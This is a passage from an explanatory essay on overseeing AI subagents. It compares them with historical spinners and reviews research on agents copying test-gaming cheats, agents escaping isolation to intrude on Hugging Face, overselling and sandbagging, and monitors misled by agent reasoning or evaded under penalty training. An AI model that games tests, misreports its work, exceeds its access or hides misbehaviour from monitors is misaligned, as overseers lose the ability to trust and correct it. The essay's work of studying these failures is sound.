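A warning in the team chat that named the faulty test and repeated the rule often reduced cheating. When the cheat was unlabelled, the warning reduced the number of cheaters from 54 to 18 out of 84. In an experiment with larger teams, one warning reduced the number from 61 to 12 out of 80, and a second warning reduced it to 2. In the networks, warnings held cheating to 12 per cent after three rounds, compared with 30 per cent without them.

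Warnings did much less once the record had labelled the cheat as accepted. After a warning, 82 per cent of agents cheated when the cheat had that label, compared with 20 per cent when it had no label. A note in the record saying that an honest agent had stopped work made almost no difference. With the note, 78 of 84 agents cheated, compared with 81 without it. Warnings may work better in the chat than in the record, but the cheat tested with the note was also labelled as accepted, which would have weakened a warning anywhere.

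Similar behaviour has appeared in a less controlled setting, the large swarms of research agents studied by Paglieri and colleagues (2026). *The Troy Moment* (Zhang, 2026) summarises the study as finding that exploits spread through shared infrastructure while other agents began whistleblowing and enforcing norms. According to Vaid, the agents who reported a cheat had no tools to stop it from spreading, and Vaid's results suggest that their warnings might also have come too late.

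A warning from the developer before work starts may be more reliable. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) told one agent in a coding team to spread a belief, for example that AI should dominate humans. In some teams, the other agents abandoned their work to promote it. A short warning about self-spreading ideas in the other agents' instructions made them almost immune. But agents can probably recognise a strange ideology more easily than a line of code written only to make a test pass. Vaid's agents all had a rule against cheating in their instructions, and many still cheated.

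### Permission or a working method

Agents might copy a cheat because they infer from the record that cheating is allowed, or because they learn from it how to pass a test that had seemed impossible. Four of Vaid's conditions, from three experiments with gpt-5.6-luna, help separate the two explanations.

| | No sign that passing code is accepted | Acceptance sentence, and a label on any cheat |
|---|---|---|
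| Empty record | 4 of 68 cheated (6%) | 30 of 68 (44%) |
| Teammate's cheat in the record | 54 of 84 (64%) | 81 of 84 (96%) |

The top row shows the effect of permission alone, because these agents saw no cheat to copy. The left-hand column mostly shows the effect of having a method to copy, although seeing a teammate's cheat also makes cheating look normal in the team. Each seems to have a large effect by itself, and nearly all the agents cheated when both were present.

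Other experiments support the permission explanation. Agents shown the same cheat copied it more often when it was labelled accepted, and many cited the acceptance in their written reasoning. Adding a note that the test was faulty cut copying by gpt-4.1 from 86 to 44 per cent, even though the cheat still worked. A general disclaimer, which described the record as for information only, was much less effective and cut the same model's copying to 80 per cent.

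The method explanation better fits the copying of rejected cheats, because agents can still copy the code after a rejection has shown that the cheat isn't allowed. When Vaid showed single agents a working cheat without saying who had written it, the number who cheated rose from 4 to 12 out of 60. Telling them it came from a teammate whose work had been accepted made no further difference. The kind of code also mattered, since agents copied cheats written by other agents in 48 of 84 cases, but cheats written by the experimenters in only 11.

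Ozer and colleagues tested peer influence without giving agents any code to copy. They put three agents in a team with a scripted fourth and gave each agent a different task, again with one faulty test. After everyone had run the tests once, the scripted teammate in some teams said that it had hardcoded the expected answer and that everyone did this. In others it said that it had left the test failing and reported it, and in the rest it stayed silent. Across 420 teams and seven models, 66.2 per cent of agents cheated when the teammate said it had hardcoded the answer, 55.7 per cent when it said it had reported the failing test, and 62.9 per cent when it was silent.

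The effect was larger than average on DeepSeek V4 Pro, which cheated 78 per cent of the time with a silent teammate, 98 per cent with a cheating one and 45 per cent with an honest one. Among agents of all models that cheated, 13.7 per cent called it normal practice after the cheating message, compared with 3.4 per cent after silence. One wrote that "the team norm is to hardcode for broken suites". The message also named the technique, so learning the method may explain part of the effect, but a claim about what the team does was evidently enough to influence some models.

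Several models' behaviour was already set before the teammate's message. GPT-5.6 Sol's code passed the faulty test on its first run in 86 per cent of cases. A warning would have to reach such a model before its first attempt.

### Models that did not copy

Claude Opus 5.5 followed the rule throughout Vaid's experiments. When it could see that an earlier cheat had been accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, so it had noticed the problem. In the experiment by Ozer and colleagues, neither Opus 5.5 nor Claude Sonnet 5.5 ever cheated, and they told the user about the teammate's cheating in 87 to 97 per cent of their final reports. The other models disclosed it in at most 20 per cent of theirs. Telling the models that a human auditor read the team chat did not reliably increase reporting.

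Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, trained small models in a way that led them to cheat, then showed the small models' code to other models as examples. One of the small models had learned to add a configuration file that made failing tests appear to pass. Claude Opus 4.7 copied this trick in 51 per cent of its submissions after seeing three examples and in 85 per cent after seeing ten. The later Claude Opus 5 copied it in 15 to 17 per cent, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in less than 1 per cent.

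The studies used different model versions, which may explain much of the conflict between their results. The type of cheat probably matters too. A configuration file looks like an ordinary part of a test setup, and Opus 4.7 was much less likely to copy a cruder trick that ended the program early, which it did in 15 to 19 per cent of submissions. Hu and colleagues also warn that a model may not copy a cheat because it cannot get the cheat to work. GPT-5.5 rarely copied the cheat at first, but did so more often when it could see test results and try again. Among the tasks it had first failed, it used the configuration trick in 14.5 per cent after three examples and 24.9 per cent after ten.

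Zhang found no copying in a smaller study of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The agents heard that a peer had edited a forbidden test file, and that the peer either went unpunished or had the change blocked as a violation. None of them edited the file in 104 runs. Some agents' instructions said that a peer's behaviour is not authorisation, but agents without this instruction did not edit the file either. Zhang counted only edits to the test file, so the study would have missed the usual form of cheating that Ozer and colleagues found in GPT-5.6 Sol. It cheated in all of their runs, usually by writing the expected answer into its own code.

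It is unclear how well this applies outside programming, because all of Vaid's tasks were coding problems with one faulty test. The first 14 experiments used a single model, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them. Cheating started without a planted cheat in the early team experiment, but mostly because of the acceptance sentence. Nobody yet knows how often a first cheat appears in the agent teams that companies use.

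### What subagents should see of rejected work

The evidence favours keeping rejected cheats out of the record that other subagents read, since a subagent cannot copy code it has never seen. Vaid did not test this measure and lists it as a question for future research.

Hiding every trace of failure would lead subagents to repeat each other's mistakes. In *MetaShare* (2026), the accuracy of a system for reviewing papers rose from 0.69 to 0.73 when its memory included failures as well as successes. In *AgentFugue* (2026), an agent trying to identify a historical shop benefited from a list of candidates that other agents had ruled out, with a reason for each.

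Workers can get these benefits without seeing the original work. *Negative Knowledge as Failure-aware Shared Memory for AutoResearch* (2026) describes a separate curator agent that examines each failed attempt and writes a short note for the other agents, choosing the type of failure from a fixed list. Zhang, Gao and colleagues use a similar design for web research in *SearchOS-V1* (2026), where each agent sees only the failures relevant to its role and the system keeps rejected findings for audit. They did not test this part separately. Summaries may also be more useful than full records. In a game-playing experiment in *OpenKAGE* (2026), 16 of 30 agents never obtained a diamond pickaxe when they shared their records word for word, compared with 6 of 30 when the system condensed the records first.

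A note that reads "Rejected for returning a fixed answer for 1900" would teach the next worker the trick, whereas "The test for 1900 is wrong, so leave it failing and report it" gives the worker an honest way to finish. For the bicycle company's market report, the note might record that a linked page does not contain the sales figure, with an instruction to mark figures that subagents cannot find as missing. The orchestrator should put such notes in the instructions of later subagents, so that the subagents read them before their first attempt.

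A curator's mistakes could also spread. *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (2026) found that agents relying on a shared memory almost always repeated a false entry if nothing contradicted it. AI judges that filtered the entries halved the damage at best. In *AgentFugue*, the same kind of memory that helped one agent led another to ignore firm requirements of its task. The supervisor therefore needs to keep the rejected work where only reviewers, not other workers, can read it.

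News of a penalty might discourage copying, but its effect varies by model. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026), agents chose between cheap suppliers and certified ones that an environmental rule favoured. When the agents heard that another company had been fined, compliance rose from 8 to 92 per cent for Grok 4.1 Fast but hardly changed for GLM 4.7 Flash. Hearing that another agent had escaped an audit significantly reduced compliance in two of the twelve models. Merely stating a small, unlikely fine cut Gemini 3 Flash's compliance from 100 to 34 per cent, apparently because it treated the fine as a price.

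Accepted work needs even more care, because an accepted cheat spreads faster and makes later warnings less effective, much as short hanks became harder to punish when some Yorkshire masters overlooked them. Vaid recommends labelling code as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. A reviewer should probably judge the code before learning whether it passed the visible tests, since most of the AI reviewers that Hu and colleagues tested let more cheats through when they saw a passing result. The record should also distinguish honest work that failed a faulty test from work that was wrong, so that subagents don't conclude that honesty gets their work rejected.

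## Reading the logs: how laboratories watch their agents

Keeping rejected work for reviewers helps only if they have time to read it. An AI agent usually leaves a full trace of its work, whereas a spinner left no record of how she had wound a hank. AI laboratories are therefore limited more by how much reviewers can read than by a lack of information.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation coordinated with one another and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated independently and had about 1,300 transcripts to read, many of them millions of tokens long. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, report that METR had AI models do much of the reading and spent roughly $400,000 on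 its analyses. By METR's last visit, OpenAI was letting it process up to 400 million tokens a minute, about as much text as a million people could read in that time.

### From a trace to a flag

In March 2026, OpenAI described a monitor for the coding agents its staff used. According to the website LLMBase, the monitor read the whole conversation, including the model's written reasoning, tool use and output. For models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI now also monitors every evaluation and every reinforcement learning run (training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks).

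A laboratory can keep its transcripts and still have no record of which ones its filters flagged. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a setting, meant only for internal use, that stopped the filters from blocking dangerous conversations. It also stopped Anthropic's systems from recording what the filters had flagged or passing it to reviewers. Anthropic could check the conversations later only because the raw transcripts still existed. It had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message that people had sent during the affected period, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, 757 of them from Anthropic's own teams.

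Monitors also differ in when they read. A monitor that checks an action before it takes effect can block it, but the agent has to wait. The thousand-agent Fermat run checked every command this way and also had a monitor that reviewed the work afterwards. OpenAI fits two of its models, Sol and Terra, with classifiers that read the model's internal activity and can cut off an unsafe answer while the model is still writing it. The monitor in OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* reads the agent's reasoning and actions while the agent keeps working, and can stop the conversation if it finds a possible problem. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that the system from March began only after a session had ended and finished within 30 minutes.

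Suppose the bicycle company's Asia subagent uploads the customer records in the first minute of a six-hour run. A check before each action could prevent the upload, but a review after the session might not reveal it for six and a half hours.

OpenAI's October 2026 system combines quick checks with slow ones. Probes take little extra computation because they read what the model has already computed, so a laboratory can run them on a great deal of material. An agent that investigates a case at length takes much more, which is presumably why OpenAI uses it later. A further automated investigation follows before people respond.

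How much activity a monitor examines at once also matters, because harmful work can be split into tasks that look harmless individually. In a 2025 espionage campaign, attackers used Claude Code against roughly thirty organisations by giving it such tasks. OpenAI has automated systems that look across conversations for patterns that would not be clear from any single moment.

Someone then has to interpret the flags. In OpenAI's March system, two teams, Safety Oversight and Security Incident Response, examined suspicious cases, and about 1,000 conversations raised alerts of moderate severity. According to the company's documentation, a flag means that someone needs to review what an agent did, and does not establish that the agent did anything wrong. Sometimes the response extends beyond one conversation. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how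 limited internal use of a long-running model revealed new kinds of failure that pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access to the model and used the failures to build new tests.

### What Anthropic's 94 per cent measures

Anthropic can use Claude to get a first reading of Claude's own conversations. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) add a short instruction after each of Claude's responses, asking it to assess the conversation so far. Claude states whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves and whether Claude refused. It also gives a priority score for human review and a one-sentence explanation. This takes little extra computation because Claude has already processed the conversation and only needs to read the instruction and write a few words.

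On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78 per cent of the conversations that a stronger AI classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94 per cent of the high-priority ones. It also flagged 1 per cent of the conversations that counted as harmless.

These figures measure agreement with another model, which can also be wrong. Suppose 100 conversations deserved high priority and the stronger classifier found only 60 of them. Self-assessment would then have caught about 56 of those 60, and perhaps few of the other 40. The measured false-positive rate could also be too high, since some conversations that only self-assessment flagged may have been harmful. Zhang and colleagues say that since June self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified.

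The study is also about people who misuse Claude. Its figures may not apply to an agent that cheats or exceeds its instructions, because the model would then be reviewing its own work.

### Ten thousand flags for 94 bad runs

Even if those figures were exactly right, most flags could still be false alarms. Suppose a laboratory runs its agents a million times, and something goes seriously wrong in 100 of the runs. A monitor that catches 94 per cent of bad runs would flag 94 of them. If it also flags 1 per cent of the 999,900 good runs, that adds 9,999 false alarms. Fewer than one in a hundred of the 10,093 flags would be real, and reviewing them all at ten minutes each would take nearly 1,700 hours.

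The result depends heavily on the base rate, which is how common bad runs are. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), from the research organisation Transluce, estimated base rates from 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. One behaviour it measured was overselling, where the agent makes its work sound more complete or certain than it is. For example, one agent said it had converted a set of tests when it had deleted one that it failed to convert. An AI judge found severe overselling in 1.8 per cent of sessions from a public collection, but in only 0.1 per cent of Transluce's own.

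The table applies the same monitor to a million runs at three base rates.

| Bad runs in a million | Bad runs caught | Good runs flagged | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (0.01%) | 94 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 1,000 (0.1%) | 940 | 9,990 | 9% |
| 18,000 (1.8%) | 16,920 | 9,820 | 63% |

For some behaviour the base rate is much higher. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports reward hacking in 50 to 96 per cent of runs when three capable open-weight models took three common tests for agents. At those rates nearly every flag would be correct, and the laboratory's problem would be handling so many. False alarms matter most for rare and serious events, which a laboratory would least like to miss.

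Hall and Thompson tested newer AI auditors, including GPT-6 Astra, on transcripts that human reviewers had labelled for METR. The best auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80 per cent of the sandbagging, in which a model hides what it can do. But their false-positive rate was 5 per cent, which would mean about 50,000 false alarms in a million runs. Catching more of the bad cases meant accepting still more false alarms. Most of the sandbagging was artificial, because researchers had told the models to do it and then removed the instructions from the transcripts.

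Hall and Thompson think such auditors are already very useful for estimating how common bad behaviour is, but not for catching nearly every case. A laboratory that knows its monitor's error rates can correct for them. If the monitor in the table flags a share f of all runs, the share that are really bad is

(f − 0.01) / 0.93,

where 0.93 is the difference between the 94 per cent and 1 per cent flagging rates. In the bottom row of the table, the monitor flags 2.674 per cent of runs, and the formula correctly gives 1.8 per cent.

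The estimate becomes unreliable when bad runs are rare. If the laboratory believed the false-positive rate was 1 per cent when it was actually 1.1 per cent, it would estimate about 1,200 bad runs in the top row, where there are only 100.

A second review can remove many of the false alarms. Suppose another monitor with the same error rates reads only the 10,093 flagged runs, and its mistakes are independent of the first monitor's. It would flag about 88 bad runs and 100 good ones, leaving reviewers with 188 cases, almost half of them real. But two monitors built from similar models may well misjudge the same good runs, as copies of a model do when they vote. If the second monitor wrongly flagged a third of the first one's false alarms, reviewers would still have more than 3,400 cases.

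Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company searched 481 million transcripts, in two stages, for cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and left 9.2 million transcripts, about 2 per cent, for Claude to review. The search found the four incidents that Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious. The first stage could safely discard so much because a model can hardly break into a system on the internet without leaving some sign that it was online, whereas overselling has no such simple sign.

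### Whether the monitor should read the agent's reasoning

An agent's written reasoning can be the clearest evidence of what it was trying to do, but it can also mislead the monitor. noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* reports that, in Anthropic's assessment, a monitor flagged 1 per cent of actions when it could read the model's reasoning and about 50 per cent when Anthropic removed the reasoning. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. A monitor that accepted the models' explanations could easily mistake a real intrusion for part of an exercise.

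METR similarly found in its investigation of the Hugging Face incident that GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models it used to read the transcripts, would often "uncritically adopt the perspective of the agent". METR also warned that these models might have made errors that nobody caught.

Removing the reasoning from every trace would be a poor general solution. In the Hugging Face incident, some agents wrote that what they were doing was probably unauthorised, and a monitor that saw only their actions would have missed this. A monitor that flags actions at a higher rate is not necessarily more accurate, since it may also be flagging more innocent ones. A laboratory could have one monitor read only the actions and another read everything, then send people the cases where the monitors disagree, though this would double the reading.

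Goodfire, a company that sells tools for interpreting AI models, found a pattern of internal activity that accompanies reward hacking and built probes to detect it. Because the probes don't rely on what the model writes, they caught some cases that monitors reading the models' reasoning had missed. They are also fast enough to use while a model is running. Goodfire has a commercial interest in this result, however, and a probe signals only that something resembles cheating, without showing a reviewer what the agent did.

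Laboratories therefore have to test their monitors as well as their agents. OpenAI tests its monitoring system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and audits samples of current traffic. In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) propose that independent evaluators inside the companies do some of this testing. They argue that developers now oversee their internal agents mainly with AI monitors, often built from their own models. Under the proposal, a developer would have to show that its monitors cover every internal use, would detect an agent operating outside the developer's control, and are themselves trustworthy.

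### Incidents that took weeks or months to recognise

Good monitoring can still fail if the right people learn of a problem too late. One of Anthropic's four incidents involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 and took place in January 2026, but Anthropic did not identify it until August. The company had disclosed the other three on 30 July after scanning about 141,000 transcripts. That scan missed a set of transcripts of runs with internet access, which staff found while gathering material to share with METR.

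So the evidence sat in Anthropic's records for about seven months, and it helped only because Anthropic had kept the transcripts. The thirty-day default in Anthropic's software kit would have deleted subagents' transcripts long before August.

People at OpenAI saw warning signs well before anyone understood them. In late May, an internal team noticed agents leaving messages for each other and getting internet access they were not supposed to have. On 5 July the security team opened an incident because the agents' activity had caused an outage, but the leaders who handled it did not know how significant the messages were. The team repaired the damage and the evaluations resumed. Over the following days, agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, and Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's security alert came on 19 July, about seven weeks after the first observation, and the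 company connected the alert to the intrusion the next day.

A more accurate monitor might have shortened the time between the intrusion and the alert. It might not have helped with the observation in May, because a team had already made it and still had to get the information to people who knew why it mattered and could halt the evaluations. Subagents have the same difficulty when only one of them has a fact and its importance depends on what somebody else knows.

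Agents can also do a lot of damage before a person reads a flag. noze reports that in one of Anthropic's incidents, an attack through PyPI, a public library of Python software, infected 15 machines in 90 minutes. After the July incident, OpenAI said it was putting much more computing power into monitoring agents' reasoning to intervene sooner, and called for safeguards that "operate at the speed of the AI agents themselves".

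The obvious way to achieve that speed is to let the monitor stop an agent without waiting for a person, but this makes false alarms more disruptive. In the example with 100 bad runs in a million, automatic stopping would interrupt 9,999 good runs to catch 94 bad ones. If each interruption loses an hour's work, that may be worth it to prevent a serious break-in, but probably not to prevent an exaggerated progress report. A laboratory could instead pause an agent only before actions that are hard to undo, such as deleting files or sending data outside the company, and leave the rest for later review.

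### Finding the agent and the step at fault

Reviewers who know that a team's run has failed may still not know which agent caused the failure. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When? (2025)* tested whether a language model could use the log to identify the agent responsible and the step at which it made the decisive error. The paper compared three ways of presenting the log to the model.

In the simplest method, the model reads the whole log before answering. It can see how each step affected later ones, but it has to find the faulty step in a long text. In another method, the model reads the log one step at a time and judges after each step whether the agent has just made a mistake. The search ends at the first "yes", so false alarms are a problem here too. If the model wrongly flags 2 per cent of good steps, it will reach an error at step 50 only 37 per cent of the time (0.98⁴⁹ ≈ 0.37).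 It also has to judge each step before seeing the consequences.

The last method is a binary search. The model reads the full log, decides which half contains the mistake, and then repeats the choice within that half. A log of 128 steps takes only seven choices, but one wrong choice sends the search to the wrong part of the log. If the model chooses correctly 90 per cent of the time, it gets all seven right just under half the time.

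At best, the models in these tests identified the right agent a little over half the time and the right step about one time in seven. They were models from early 2025, and current ones may do considerably better. But locating an error is harder than the task Hall and Thompson set their auditors, who only had to decide whether a transcript contained misbehaviour. An auditor can correctly judge that a run went wrong and still blame the wrong agent.

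For integration failures, it may be unclear which agent is at fault. If a market report counts Turkey twice, reviewers could reasonably blame the Asia subagent, the Europe subagent, or the orchestrator that never told them where Turkey belonged.

Reviewers can use a trace to test whether a suspected error caused a bad report. They can return the system to the point just before the error, correct that step and let the agents continue. If the report then comes out right, the correction may have fixed it, but agents can also give different answers on different attempts. Reviewers would therefore need to run the job with and without the correction, several times each, and compare how often each version succeeds.

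## How far AI subagents resemble outworkers

A merchant who traced a short hank of yarn to a spinner could ask a magistrate to fine her, but a company that traces a false sales figure to a subagent has no one to fine. Economists have studied when penalties deter workers and when inspection is worthwhile. They mostly had human workers in mind, so some of their results apply to subagents much better than others.

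### When a fine deters

Suppose a spinner gains g pence each time she returns short yarn, and with probability p a magistrate convicts her and fines her F pence. If she cares only about money, cheating pays whenever g is greater than p × F. The fine from 1774 was five shillings, or 60 pence. If we assume she gains one penny each time, cheating pays unless magistrates convict her for at least one offence in sixty.

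The worsted inspectors may not have secured convictions for as many as one offence in sixty. Cheshire averaged 56 convictions a year, which would meet that rate only if the county's spinners committed no more than 3,360 offences a year, or about 65 a week. Nobody counted the offences, but there could easily have been more. But losing fifteen days' pay at once could hurt a poor household more than sixty separate pennies helped it, so a lower risk of conviction might still have deterred a spinner.

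A harsher penalty can deter less if employers hesitate to use it. Suppose a spinner dreaded hard labour and a whipping as much as losing 300 pence, but her employer did not want her whipped, so only one offence in a thousand led to a conviction. The expected penalty would be equivalent to 0.3 pence. With a 60-penny fine imposed for one offence in fifty, it would be 1.2 pence, enough to outweigh the penny.

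A deployed model has no savings from which to pay a fine, and a subagent usually starts its next job with no memory of the last one. A company can write a threat into the instructions, but models respond inconsistently. In the supplier experiment by Okamoto and colleagues, news of a fine greatly changed one model's behaviour but hardly affected another's. A developer can impose a lasting penalty only by training the model.

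### Penalties that teach concealment

A fined spinner decides for herself whether to risk cheating again, whereas reinforcement learning adjusts the model so that whatever earned more reward becomes more common. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) offers a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common. A penalty is a training pressure too, but it applies only to cheating that a monitor detects.

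*Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) analyses an agent that earns rewards for completing tasks and loses some when an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. For example, suppose a completed task earns 10 points. Honest attempts succeed 40 per cent of the time, so they earn 4 points on average. Attempts that cheat succeed 90 per cent of the time and earn 9, but the monitor catches half of them and deducts 20 points for each one. Cheating therefore earns 9 − 10 = −1 point on average, so training favours honesty.

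Suppose some attempts involve cheating that the monitor catches only a tenth of the time. These attempts average 9 − 2 = 7 points, more than honest work, so training favours this kind of cheating. Raising the penalty to 60 points would cut the average to 3, but cheating that the monitor caught one time in twenty would still average 6.

Baum concludes that more training can make a model better at evading the monitor and therefore less safe. A better monitor helps but leaves the same incentive to evade it. Separate training in good behaviour may not solve the problem either, because an agent that can tell the two kinds of training apart could learn to obey the rules in only one. This is an argument about incentives, and how often models learn to evade the monitor depends on whether they ever try a method that it misses.

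Google saw something similar. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning. According to figures from Google's safety report, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with reward hacking became 61 per cent less frequent during the run, while signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions became 26 per cent more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

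If those signs are a fair guide to the number of hacks, there would have been 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Silent hacks would have risen from about 11 to 46, while those the model mentioned openly would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Anyone who judged the model by how often it wrote about hacking would have seen a large improvement. Similarly, a magistrate who fined spinners for admitting to short reeling would soon hear fewer admissions.

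The run was small, and Google did not use it for any production model. In a comparable run after Google had hidden the model's reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop. Google cites the episode to show why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. A developer can still use that reasoning to find out what went wrong and then fix a faulty test or an unclear instruction.

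Training does not always lead to concealment. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. A drop in detected cheating could mean that models cheat less or that they hide it better, just as few convictions could mean that spinners were honest or that inspectors were idle. The Claude models that reported faulty tests to their users are stronger evidence of honesty, because they disclosed the problem without being asked.

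### Rewarding only what can be counted

Rewards can also distort work when nobody cheats. In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) set out to explain why employers often pay fixed wages even when they can measure output well. Their answer depends on workers dividing limited time and attention among several tasks.

Suppose a spinner can spend each hour making more thread or making her thread more even. Her employer pays by the hank and never measures evenness, so she has no financial reason to spend time on it. Raising the piece rate makes this worse, because each hour of careful work then costs her more in lost pay. Under a fixed wage she loses nothing by taking care. Fixed pay can therefore be better for the employer even if he can measure length perfectly, provided she will do a reasonable amount of work without piece rates.

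A model does not get tired, but it has to finish within a limited number of searches and amount of text. If training rewarded the bicycle company's subagents for the number of figures with links in their reports, they might use all those searches to find more figures rather than to check whether the figures measure the same thing.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest that employers put tasks they can measure easily into one job, where strong incentives do little harm, and tasks that are hard to measure into another, with weaker incentives. This favours splitting AI work in the same way. One subagent could look up figures under strict grading while another writes the analysis for a person to judge.

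The separation is less complete when both subagents are copies of one model, because training for one job can change how the model does others. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) cites a model that researchers trained to put security flaws into code. The model also began suggesting that a user hire an assassin to deal with marital trouble. An employer who gives one person two jobs can usually expect less spillover between them.

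### When checking pieces pays

A company that cannot deter faults can still check for them. Suppose 2 per cent of pieces contain a fault, each fault that gets through costs 100, and a check costs 1 per piece and catches 90 per cent of faults. Without checks, faults cost an average of 2 per piece. With checks, the company pays an average of 1.2 per piece, made up of 1 for the check and 0.2 for missed faults.

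But suppose half the faults are like the double-counted Turkey and appear only when the pieces are combined. The check still costs 1. Missing a tenth of the ordinary faults adds 0.1, and missing all of the others adds 1.0. The total is 2.1, so the company would do slightly better with no checks.

In general, checking a piece pays if it costs less than

f × v × d × L,

where f is the share of pieces with a fault, v is the share of faults visible in a single piece, d is the share of visible faults that the check catches, and L is the loss from a missed fault. With these numbers the value of a check is 1.8 × v, so checking pays only if at least 56 per cent of faults are visible in a single piece.

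The company could also check the assembled report. Suppose this check costs 0.2 per piece and catches 80 per cent of the faults that appear only in the whole report, and no other faults. The table shows the average cost per piece.

| | All faults visible in single pieces | Half visible only in the whole |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Check every piece | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| Check only the whole | 2.2 | 1.4 |
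| Check both | 1.4 | 1.5 |

AI can make checks much cheaper, which can change which option costs least. If a model checked each piece for 0.1 and caught only 60 per cent of the visible faults, checking both the pieces and the whole would cost 0.9 in the right-hand column, less than any option in the table. A mediocre check can be worthwhile if it is cheap enough, but checking single pieces still doesn't replace checking the whole.

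*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) proposes that an AI system should keep splitting a task until it can verify each piece precisely, for example with a formal proof or an automated test. In the formula, this should raise d and reduce the work each check takes. But it can also lower v, because every split creates another place where the pieces may not fit. Ten sections of a report form 45 pairs that could contradict each other, and twenty sections form 190. The proposal works best where a program can also check that the pieces fit together, as Lean did for Fermat's Last Theorem.

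Tomašev and colleagues recognise that delegation has other overheads, such as negotiating the task, writing its specification and verifying the result. For short, routine, low-stakes jobs, they expect these overheads to outweigh the benefit, so an agent should do the work itself.

### Work that nobody can credit to one person

Economists usually trace the problem of supervising joint work to Alchian and Demsetz (1972), *Production, Information Costs, and Economic Organization*. They imagine two men lifting heavy cargo into a truck. Anyone can see how much cargo the men load in a day, but not how hard each one lifts, so either man can slack off and let part of the resulting loss fall on the other.

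Alchian and Demsetz argue that such a team benefits from having someone who specialises in watching the others and can replace them. The watcher might slack too, so they propose letting the watcher keep whatever money is left after everyone else has been paid. Slacking then reduces the watcher's own income.

A spinner worked alone, and her employer could in principle measure her hank without knowing what anyone else had done, so by this theory he had less need to watch her work. A sales figure for India is similar, because the company can check it separately. The double-counted total is more like the cargo, because the two pieces of work were sound but produced a bad result together.

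Human teams shirk partly because people dislike effort. Hadfield and Koh point out that developers could in principle design AI agents not to shirk, which would make monitoring for shirking unnecessary. But subagents that never shirk can still misunderstand their instructions or lack a fact they need, and the finished report may not show which subagent went wrong.

A company can investigate by rerunning the job, leaving out one subagent at a time. For a team of ten, this means running ten extra versions of the job, several times each.

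The profit-sharing solution transfers less well to AI subagents. An orchestrator cannot keep the money left over from a well-run project, so profit gives it no reason to supervise carefully, and somebody at the company has to care whether the report is right. Even with people, giving supervisors the profit had drawbacks. Winchester's inside contractors had good reason to control costs, but also to hide how they did it.

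### Advantages the merchant did not have

Traces make subagents easier to oversee than outworkers, even if reviewers read only a few. A merchant had to decide in advance which cottages to visit, and could see only what happened during the visit. The bicycle company can wait for the finished report, pick a figure that looks odd, and read the trace to see how the subagent found it. It can also read a random sample of traces to estimate how often subagents guess.

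A company can also check subagents' work by rerunning it, if the work is safe to repeat. It can ask two subagents for the same sales figure and compare their answers, whereas a merchant could not have two people each spin the same pound of wool. Rerunning a task does not undo its effects, such as an upload of customer records.

Identical copies can make supervision easier or harder. Suppose 1,000 spinners each make a bad hank in 2 per cent of weeks, independently of one another. Their employer gets about 20 bad hanks a week. If 1,000 copies of a model share a flaw that affects all of them in 2 per cent of weeks, the company also averages 20 bad results a week, but it gets none in most weeks and 1,000 in a bad one. Checking a single copy in a bad week would reveal the problem, and one correction to the model or its instructions might fix every copy. But comparing the copies with each other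 would reveal nothing. Hadfield and Koh warn that such shared mistakes can also spread across companies that use the same agent, so they do not average out across the economy.

A subagent cannot leave for a more lenient master, as a Yorkshire spinner could, which makes strict supervision easier. Developers could still face similar competition for customers, who may prefer an agent whose monitors interrupt it less often.

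Subagents also earn no wages and have no household to feed, so they lack a spinner's most obvious motive for keeping some of the wool. Their supervisors don't have to weigh the loss of a few pence of material against the hardship a fine would cause. But subagents may still misuse resources for other reasons. For example, a subagent may use too much computing power because training rewarded it only for succeeding.

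### Problems they share

Both kinds of work are harder to supervise when the measures are poor, such as a count of the turns of yarn in a hank or a set of tests the subagent can see. A subagent may try far more ways of passing a test than a spinner had of passing an inspection. A company can respond by changing its tests often and hiding some of them, whereas the customary length of a hank had to stay the same for years.

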